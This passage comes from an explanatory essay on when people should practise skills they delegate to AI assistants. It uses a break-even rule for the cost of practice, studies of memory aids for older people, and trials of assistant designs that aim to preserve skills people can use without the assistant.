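Learning the birthdays and going over them would take him five hours a year. If the reminders stopped, he would miss a few and have to apologise.

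A refresher on the signs of a stroke takes two hours. Tom is unlikely to need the knowledge, but a delay in calling an ambulance could leave someone permanently disabled. Even when the assistant is working, he won't describe Ruth's symptoms to it if he thinks she is just tired, so he needs to know enough to realise he should ask.

Dividing c by h gives the chance above which practice is worthwhile. For the stroke, this is 40 ÷ 100,000, or one in 2,500, so Tom should practise even if the true risk is only a tenth of his estimate. For the birthdays, it is 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5. No chance can be higher than 1, so learning them isn't worth the time even if he is certain to lose the reminders. He would do better to copy the dates onto a paper calendar, which takes ten minutes and prevents nearly all the harm. People should therefore compare practice with the quickest backup as well as with doing nothing.

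The US Navy made a similar choice about navigating by the stars. Its university training programme stopped teaching this in 2000, and the Naval Academy followed in 2006. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the academy brought it back in 2015, as three hours within a longer navigation course. Satellite navigation can fail because of a cyberattack, an electrical fault or a broken satellite, and some of these failures could affect many ships at once. Nobody can estimate p precisely, but h could be a lost ship and c is three hours. Three hours can't make anyone an expert navigator, though, so the course would prevent only part of the harm.

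### Where the rule fails

The break-even calculation helps when p is uncertain, but only if the answer is clear by a wide margin. Tom has no good way to estimate the chance that a company will close his account or retire the model he likes. If a skill is worth practising at a risk of 5% but not at 2%, the calculation can't help him much.

It also treats every decision as separate. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable while all of them together wear the skill away. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show mathematically how this could happen. In their model, skill grows on the tasks people do themselves and decays on those they hand over. If someone always hands over the same share of tasks, d, their skill eventually settles at:

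(1 − d) ÷ (1 − d + Δd)

The best possible skill is 1, and Δ is the strength of decay from disuse relative to learning from practice. If Δ is 2, a person who hands over 30% of the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and one who hands over 60% ends up with 0.25.

But people don't usually keep the share fixed. In the full model, they hand over more whenever the AI does better than they do, which lowers their skill and makes the AI look better still. They end up either doing everything themselves with full skill or handing over everything with none, and a small difference at the start can decide which. With a better AI, more people end up handing over everything, and their results look good for longer along the way. Huang and Vishnoi didn't fit the model to data on real people, so it can't predict how often this happens. It does suggest why Tom could apply the rule sensibly every year and still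 regret the result.

It also matters how long a skill takes to relearn. If Tom could relearn a skill in a weekend, he can safely let it go until he needs it, whereas a skill that takes years to rebuild is worth more practice now. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models an extreme case in which people can learn only by building on skill they already have, so a skill that has fallen to zero never comes back, even after the AI has gone. That result comes from the choice of equation, which would also prevent anyone from learning anything for the first time. More plausibly, a skill takes longer to recover the less of it is left.

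**Skills for supervising the assistant** matter even if a person never loses access. An accountant who checks her assistant's totals must be able to spot a wrong one on any working day. For a skill like hers, p should be the chance that the assistant makes a mistake that nobody else catches. She may therefore have good reason to keep practising her checking even if she could let her typing skills lapse.

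The rule doesn't fit skills that people value for their own sake, because it counts practice only as a burden. Someone who loves cooking has no reason to stop just because an assistant can plan the meals. Tom may even have a reason to remember his oldest friend's birthday himself, if the friend is touched that he did so without a reminder.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the more hopeful possibility that people who delegate technical skills could put more effort into judgement and character. But it finds no sure way to stop people from always handing over one narrow skill first. It suggests that people reflect on how their abilities may be declining, but this may not help much because people are poor judges of what they can do unaided.

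**Harm to other people** is easy to overlook. If Tom doesn't learn the signs of a stroke, he saves two hours and Ruth bears most of the risk. A firm that gives all its junior work to AI saves money now, but may have nobody to promote in ten years. *Intelligent AI Delegation* makes a similar point about apprenticeships. The firm's rivals and customers would bear part of the harm from a shortage of trained people, so the firm has too little reason to prevent it.

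When a whole group relies on the same assistant, each member may also assume that someone else has kept the skill. But the group doesn't need everyone to practise. An office of 50 may need only three or four people who can still read a contract without help, as long as the others know who they are.

### People whose memory is failing

When someone's memory is getting worse, practice may take more effort and preserve less. Without an aid, the person may miss tablets and appointments, depend more on a relative or be unable to go on living at home.

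Older couples already compensate for each other in this way. Harris and colleagues studied 58 long-married couples and found that older people reported relying on others slightly more (a correlation of 0.26 with age). Husbands and wives also resembled each other closely in how much they used calendars, lists and other physical aids (a correlation of 0.71). Some couples kept separate diaries and compared them every couple of months. Several said they now needed to be more disciplined about writing things down, and one man called this "accommodation to the fact that your memory is deteriorating".

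The correlation with age comes from a questionnaire that people filled in only once, so it doesn't show that anyone's reliance grew. The researchers also recruited people without diagnosed memory problems. Still, these couples seem to have treated growing reliance as a sensible way to manage. But a husband who uses the calendar only through his wife loses her help and the calendar if she dies.

Trials of electronic memory aids are mostly encouraging, though the better-designed trials found smaller benefits. *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial of pagers with 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had problems with memory, attention or planning, mostly after a head injury or stroke. The pagers reminded them to do things such as take medicine and keep appointments. Some received a pager after two weeks and the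 others seven weeks after that. Of those who finished the trial, more than 80% managed everyday tasks significantly better with the pager than before, and most of these were still doing better seven weeks after giving it back.

The people with brain injuries did far better without reminders than Dupre and Ball's students, who did badly when promised reminders failed to appear. This may be because the students had to remember new word pairs, whereas someone who takes a tablet at eight every morning can build a habit that continues without the pager. If so, losing an assistant should do less harm to daily routines than to one-off appointments. Some of the people with brain injuries may also have been recovering anyway.

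In *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2022), 52 people with an average age of 75 learned to use either a reminder app or a voice recorder on a phone. All had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a noticeable decline that leaves most everyday abilities intact. After four weeks, they reported remembering their plans much better, but they completed only about half of the tasks the researchers set them. Everyone had one of the two apps, so the trial can't show how much people would have improved without either. *Metamemory* describes a trial by El Haj and colleagues of 22 people with Alzheimer's disease, in which those with a smartphone calendar forgot fewer events than those with a paper one.

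These studies are small. In *Smartphone apps benefit memory and quality of life*, Siegfreid (2024) notes that a 2017 Cochrane review found no high-quality studies showing that such technology benefits people with dementia.

A much larger trial has since tested a tablet app for people with mild cognitive impairment. Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*, randomly assigned 1,078 people in Spain and Sweden to either their usual care or usual care plus the app, which gave reminders about medicines and appointments and included games and photographs. After 18 months, people with the app scored 0.75 points higher on a quality-of-life scale that runs from 13 to 52, a statistically significant but very small gain. They were not significantly better at taking their medicine, and about 40% of participants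 dropped out.

The two groups' scores on a general test of thinking and memory did not differ significantly either. So there was no sign that 18 months of reminders had harmed people's thinking or memory, though the test is fairly crude and the dropouts could have hidden an effect.

None of these trials tested a conversational assistant. One that could answer the same question ten times a day without irritation might help more than a pager, but it could also give a confident wrong answer to someone who can no longer recognize the mistake. A person with failing memory may also not notice that the reminders have stopped. Under the rule, it would usually make sense for such a person to rely on the assistant and put the effort into a backup, such as a relative who knows what the assistant keeps track of and would notice if it stopped working.

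## Which designs keep people able to manage without the assistant?

A relative who knows what the assistant keeps track of is a backup that needs no software. Keeping a skill is harder because people mostly use their skills while the assistant is there, and its design affects how much of the work they still do themselves. Designers have tried showing people how much work they delegate, giving hints before answers, delaying help and requiring people to plan first. Only some of the trials then tested people without AI. The rest measured trust, satisfaction or the quality of assisted work, all of which can improve while unaided performance stays the same or falls.

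### Telling people how much they hand over

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones without AI. Most practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when asked.

Some participants also got feedback after each practice problem. A short message described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problems. A chart showed who had done the working, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback never told people how much help to ask for.

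Others got a reward scheme. A correct answer earned ten points if they had used no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. These were the average results:

| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
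| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The reward had no significant effect on either.

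Both effects of feedback are only just significant on a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction, and neither would be significant on the more usual two-sided test. Maier and colleagues had registered the one-sided test in advance, so they didn't pick it to suit the data. The gain in test scores was five or six percentage points, with or without the reward.

It is also unclear how much harm there was to prevent. People who had only the assistant did slightly worse on the test than people who had no AI, but the difference wasn't significant. Those who got feedback did about as well as people who had no AI, so the feedback may have prevented a small loss, but it didn't make them better at fractions than ordinary practice would have.

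The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. About as many people asked for at least one with feedback (38%) as without it (39%). But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with 70% for people without it. Feedback didn't make people better at predicting their test scores, so it changed their behavior without giving them a more accurate idea of what they could do alone.

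The feedback had little visible downside. People solved as many practice problems with it as without it, and found the work less effortful than the reward group did. The main limits are that the test came right after a short practice session and that everyone with an assistant knew it was coming. Tom has no such warning, and a message about his habits might mean less to him if he doesn't expect to need the skill.

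### Putting a price on help

Maier and colleagues' points had no cash value, but in the logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, each request for help cost participants either 1.5 or 2.7 cents of their bonus. People charged the higher price asked for help about half as often (3.3 requests on average, compared with 6.7), though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

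Without the AI, all groups were about equally accurate. But people who had paid the lower price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had paid the higher price and 92 for those who had never had AI. A small charge may therefore help people stay fast, even if it doesn't affect their accuracy. But a charge discourages useful questions as well as lazy ones. Maier and colleagues' reward had this problem, since people in that group used the assistant less overall but still asked for the full answer in 63% of the cases where they used it.

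Rationing is another way to make people think before they ask. *AI literacy over tool design (2026)* describes a seven-week pilot with 33 master's students, about half of whom used a study coach that allowed 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI a session. They also had to write a short reflection at the end and label any code that came from AI. A pilot this small can show whether students tolerate such rules, but not much about what they can do afterwards.

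### Hints before answers

Many tutoring systems give a hint or ask a question where an ordinary assistant would give the answer. This is meant to prevent missed learning. The best evidence for this design is still the Turkish experiment, in which students who had used a hint-giving tutor did about as well without AI as students who had never had it.

*Beyond Access (2026)* found a more favourable pattern in an undergraduate statistics course. On the last of three quizzes taken without help, students who used AI in a guided way scored 23 percentage points higher than students who hadn't used it. On the final exam, the difference was 14 points and not statistically significant. But the researchers grouped students by how they actually behaved, so the guided group may have contained better students, although its practice scores weren't higher.

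The longest trial in this area lasted 12 weeks and involved more than 200 students from chess clubs. According to INSEAD Knowledge, all of them trained on a platform that gave automatic tips at key moments, and half could also press a button for help at any time. Students who got only the automatic tips improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who also had the button (Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*).

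This is the strongest sign that the way people get help can affect a skill over months. However, Poulidis's *Research platform overview* describes the button as revealing solutions, so the students who had it differed from the others both in when they could get help and in how much they could get. The trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the tips were better than ordinary practice.

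Hints can annoy people. *Guardrails or Roadblocks? (2026)* reports a randomised trial in which 132 students in an introductory programming course used one of four AI teaching assistants. Students gave the lowest ratings to the version that taught through questions and had full information about what they were working on, and said it helped them less to finish the task. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. A student who has no idea how to start may be unable to answer the assistant's question either, and so get nothing from it.

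### Trying first

A designer can also give people the full answer only after they have worked alone for a while. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 Americans. Each person played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and had to write an essay explaining their decision.

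The researchers gave people either 10 or 30 minutes. Some had a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust.

With only ten minutes, people did best if they had the chatbot from the start. They averaged 3.8 points if they had it for the first third of the time and 3.5 if they had it throughout, compared with 2.8 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to write better essays than those who started with the chatbot.

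A later test, in which everyone summarised the documents from memory, is a better measure of unaided performance than the essays, which some people wrote with AI. Among those given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less than people who never had it. More time greatly improved recall for people who began alone, but not for those who began with the chatbot. The groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so people who began with the chatbot probably wouldn't have noticed the loss.

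Starting without the assistant therefore seems to help people remember what they were working on, but to make their work worse when time is short. An assistant shouldn't insist on a first attempt from someone who has a meeting in ten minutes. The memory test came immediately afterward, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted.

Zhi and colleagues cite a mathematics experiment by Kumar and colleagues that more directly supports trying first. AI explanations improved students' test scores most when the students had attempted the problems before seeing the explanations. Explaining one's thinking may help too. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, the people who explained their reasoning most often while using AI later did better alone than people who had never had AI. But they weren't assigned to explain their reasoning, and people who can do so may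 already be better at the task.

Some people don't need such restrictions. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that only 9% of the students who used an ordinary assistant had mainly let it do the work. This may help explain why students with access to one did better on later tests without it. The students also knew that a test would follow and that their pay depended on it. A restriction that helps the 9% could hinder the other students.

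### Do the study modes work?

The main assistants now have study modes that combine several of these ideas. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education (2025)* describes ChatGPT's Study Mode as guiding the user step by step with questions and hints instead of giving a full answer. Gemini's Guided Learning explains a subject gradually and checks understanding with short questions. Maier and colleagues list Claude's Learning Mode, which also relies on guiding questions, as a third example.

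At least one of these modes, Guided Learning, has had a public trial, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* omits. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Guided Learning in about half their lessons, while the other classes had ordinary lessons. In the Guided Learning lessons, each pair of pupils shared a device, and the teacher set the goals, wrote starting questions and led a discussion afterwards.

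Classes with Guided Learning scored 0.26 standard deviations higher at the end (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. Only 2% of Gemini's messages gave direct solutions, and only 5% of conversations were about getting answers.

Google ran this trial with a partner, Fab AI, so it wasn't independent, though an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The trial shows that trained teachers with Guided Learning got better results than ordinary lessons did, in a country short of qualified teachers. More importantly, it can't show whether Guided Learning is better than ordinary Gemini, which is the choice facing someone with the app on a phone. No independent trial seems to have compared a study mode with the normal version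 of the same assistant.

### Planning before the assistant writes

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research tested a design for office work. They had 297 American knowledge workers each write two briefs with an assistant running on GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client's firm.

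For the first brief, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people to an extra planning stage, which they call a scaffold. After someone typed a request, an on-screen panel showed questions about what the brief should say, who would read it, what the reader should do as a result and how much detail to include. A second panel then offered ways to analyse the problem, structure the brief and check for difficulties. The assistant wrote a draft only after these steps. The other 144 people had an ordinary chat window beside the document. Everyone had the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

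| Measure | With planning stage | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minutes on the first brief | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Minutes on the second brief | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Mental load during the first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Quality of instructions to the AI for the second brief (0 to 39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled the topic of the first brief after three days | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled the topic of the second brief after three days | 54% | 38% |

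The planning stage improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations, as scored by a language model that read the text without its formatting. The advantage was 0.21 on the second brief, which participants wrote without the planning stage. Human raters, who read 107 of the briefs with their original formatting, favored the planning group by a wider margin.

But everyone still had the assistant for the second brief, so the trial didn't test whether anyone could write a brief alone. Of the three scores, it raised A and didn't measure U. People seem to have learned how to give an assistant clear instructions. That skill would help someone who has to switch to another assistant, but not during an outage that affects all of them.

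Only the memory result concerns what people could do without AI. It is encouraging but weak, because only 159 people answered the follow-up and the confidence intervals are so wide that the effect could be tiny or very large. The effect remained significant when the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. The question was also easy. People only had to name the topic, and the researchers gave credit even if they mixed up the two briefs. Even so, more than half of those who had used the ordinary chat window couldn't do this after three days.

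Kewenig and colleagues mention another study in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model. These students did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without the model. Planning first might work the same way, but testing this would require taking the assistant away.

People produced better work, but they took 70% longer over the first brief, found the assistant less helpful (by 0.34 points on a five-point scale) and felt less in control.

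### Learning when to doubt an assistant

Someone who trusts an assistant too much may hand over work they need to check. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* describes an attempt to prevent this by giving students a deliberately weak model, small enough to run on a laptop and unreliable enough that they would catch its mistakes.

The 42 students were taking a university course on data visualisation. They all did the same exercises, but the researchers randomly assigned some to work out their own approach before consulting the model, some to check its output against the course materials, and some to use it however they liked. Students rated how credible they found the AI before, during and after the course.

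By the end, students who had to think first trusted it least (5.65, adjusted for their initial ratings), followed by those who had to check (6.22) and those with no rules (6.60). Only the difference between the think-first and no-rules groups was statistically significant. Midway through the course, trust had risen among students with no rules, so working with a weak model wasn't enough to make people more sceptical.

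Everyone in the trial used the same weak model, so the results can't show whether a strong one would have taught doubt just as well. The trial also measured how much people trusted the model, but not whether they doubted it at the right times or could do the exercises alone. A student who learns to distrust a weak model might later waste time checking a good one.

The weak model has another advantage that the study didn't test. A compressed version needs only 3 to 4 gigabytes of memory and works without an internet connection. If people practised with one occasionally, they would have a substitute that no company could withdraw, though it would be much less capable.

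People may also feel that a design has made them more independent when it hasn't. *HelpCoach (2026)* tested a system that helps people ask AI for specific help. Users said the system had helped them manage their own learning, but their questionnaire scores for managing effort and seeking help changed no more than those of people without it.

### Practising without the assistant

Few trials have tested the designs that seem most natural for someone who will use an assistant for years, such as help that fades as skill grows. Tom's assistant might do his whole tax return in the first year and explain each step. In the second year it would ask him to fill in his income himself, and by the fourth it would only check the result. Kewenig and colleagues recommend support that fades, but they removed theirs all at once. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses (2026)*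 reports finding no study of whether tutors that withhold answers adjust their help when a student stays stuck. Fading may suit a weekly task better than a yearly one, because Tom could forget the steps between one tax return and the next.

Another proposal is for the assistant to ask users to recall what they decided last time before it shows them the answer. If Tom asks about his insurance, it might first ask him which insurer he chose and why. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that people remember something better after producing it themselves than after reading it. Tom would also find out when he only thinks he knows the answer, as he used to when Ruth was there to ask. But nobody seems to have tried this with an assistant's stored memory of its user, and most people would find it maddening if it happened every time.

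A simpler approach is to schedule work without the assistant, choosing tasks that exercise the skills most likely to fade. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had lost more of their judgement than of their manual skill, so a simulator session with an unexplained fault would exercise what had faded better than an hour of flying by hand. By the same reasoning, an accountant should practise by looking for a mistake in a finished spreadsheet rather than by filling in a blank one.

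The pilot study shows which skills to worry about, but not how often people need to practise them. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did some examinations without AI. If the AI caused the fall, regular unaided work didn't prevent it, perhaps because the doctors had no reason to treat it as practice. Someone who works without the assistant one day a month might need to give the work their full attention and check the results afterwards.

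### Keeping the knowledge somewhere else

None of these designs would have saved Bucher's folders. People can't keep two years of lecture notes in memory through practice, so stored knowledge needs a copy and someone who can find that copy. The following designs are proposals, and no trial seems to have tested whether they help people who lose an assistant.

The most basic design is a record that the user owns and can read without the assistant, such as a document on a computer or a folder of paper. The jeweller might ask the assistant once a month to write out everything it has stored about stock, prices and clients, then check the list and save it. This keeps details that a summary would drop, and the saved copy is still there if the account closes without warning and the export tools can't be used. It takes perhaps half an hour a month, and the most likely failure is that people stop doing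 it.

A record of facts doesn't preserve the thinking behind them, so people could also store each important decision with its reasons. For Tom, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Stay with the same home insurer |
| Date | 3 March |
| Reason | It covers flooding, and the cheaper policy doesn't |
| Who worked it out | The assistant compared prices; Tom read the flood clause |
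| Reconsider if | The price goes above £600 |
| Papers | Blue folder, second drawer |

The line about who worked out the reason would help Tom judge how far to trust it later, when he may not remember whether it was his. The line about when to reconsider matters because an accurately recorded reason can still go out of date. Writing an entry takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing for an insurance policy but not for a choice of restaurant.

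The last proposal is for a second person to know where things are. Ruth doesn't need to know Tom's policy number if she knows about the blue folder. Groups did well after Moreland and Myaskovsky told them about one another's strengths, which is indirect evidence for this proposal. Locations are easy to pass on, but they can be wrong, as with the plumber's number, so Ruth should occasionally try to find something without asking. If Benjamin and his wife had tried this while he was alive, she would have discovered the problem with "numbers.rev" in five minutes.

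A second person who can find all of Tom's records could misuse them. If that person is his spouse, a house fire might destroy the records and kill the person who knows about them, so a sister in another town might be a better choice.

### Will anyone leave these features on?

The main objection to designs that make people work harder is that people will switch them off. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods (2026)*, a teacher describes building a tutor that asked questions instead of giving answers, for a class of about fifteen. It worked very well for students who wanted to learn but was useless for those who wanted the answer, because an ordinary chatbot was "two browser tabs away".

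There is plenty of evidence that people choose the easier option when they can. In Kewenig and colleagues' trial, 40% of people copied much of the task's wording into their instructions to the assistant for the second brief, even though the best briefs earned a bonus. Google notes that voluntary use of new educational and development programmes often stays around 5%. In its own trial, 69% of pupils in the Guided Learning classes reached the intended 12 hours, but their teachers had put it into the timetable.

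Defaults may therefore matter more than options. In *Relying on LLMs (2026)*, five university instructors argued that when a student wants an essay or a programming quiz done, assistants should ask questions by default, not only after the student chooses a study mode. Maier and colleagues' experiment offers weak evidence that a mild default can be enough. Their assistant would give any answer, but only on request, and 39% of the people who had the assistant alone asked for one. In Liu and colleagues' similar experiment, 61% said they had used the assistant mainly for answers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Maier's participants had been told about the unaided test and came from another country. A fairly inexpensive trial that changed only the default would settle whether it makes the difference.

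A default designed for learning would annoy someone who only wants to finish a letter, and most people have no reason to keep every skill. Maier and colleagues accept this and suggest giving complete answers immediately when the user wants to get something done. The assistant then has to work out whether the user wants to learn or to finish a task, and a student with a deadline has a strong incentive to mislead it.

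The other part of the objection is that companies gain when people can't manage without their product. These trials don't measure that directly, but a company could create dependence without intending to. A company that chose features by how helpful people found them would have dropped Kewenig and colleagues' planning stage, which improved the work but lowered the ratings. Schools and employers have a better reason to insist on such features, because it hurts them too when a student fails an exam or an office can't work through an outage.

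Feedback like Maier and colleagues' is probably the easiest of these designs for a company to accept, since it doesn't withhold anything. People can keep the records and involve a second person without the company's agreement. For example, Tom can start a document this afternoon and tell Ruth where it is.
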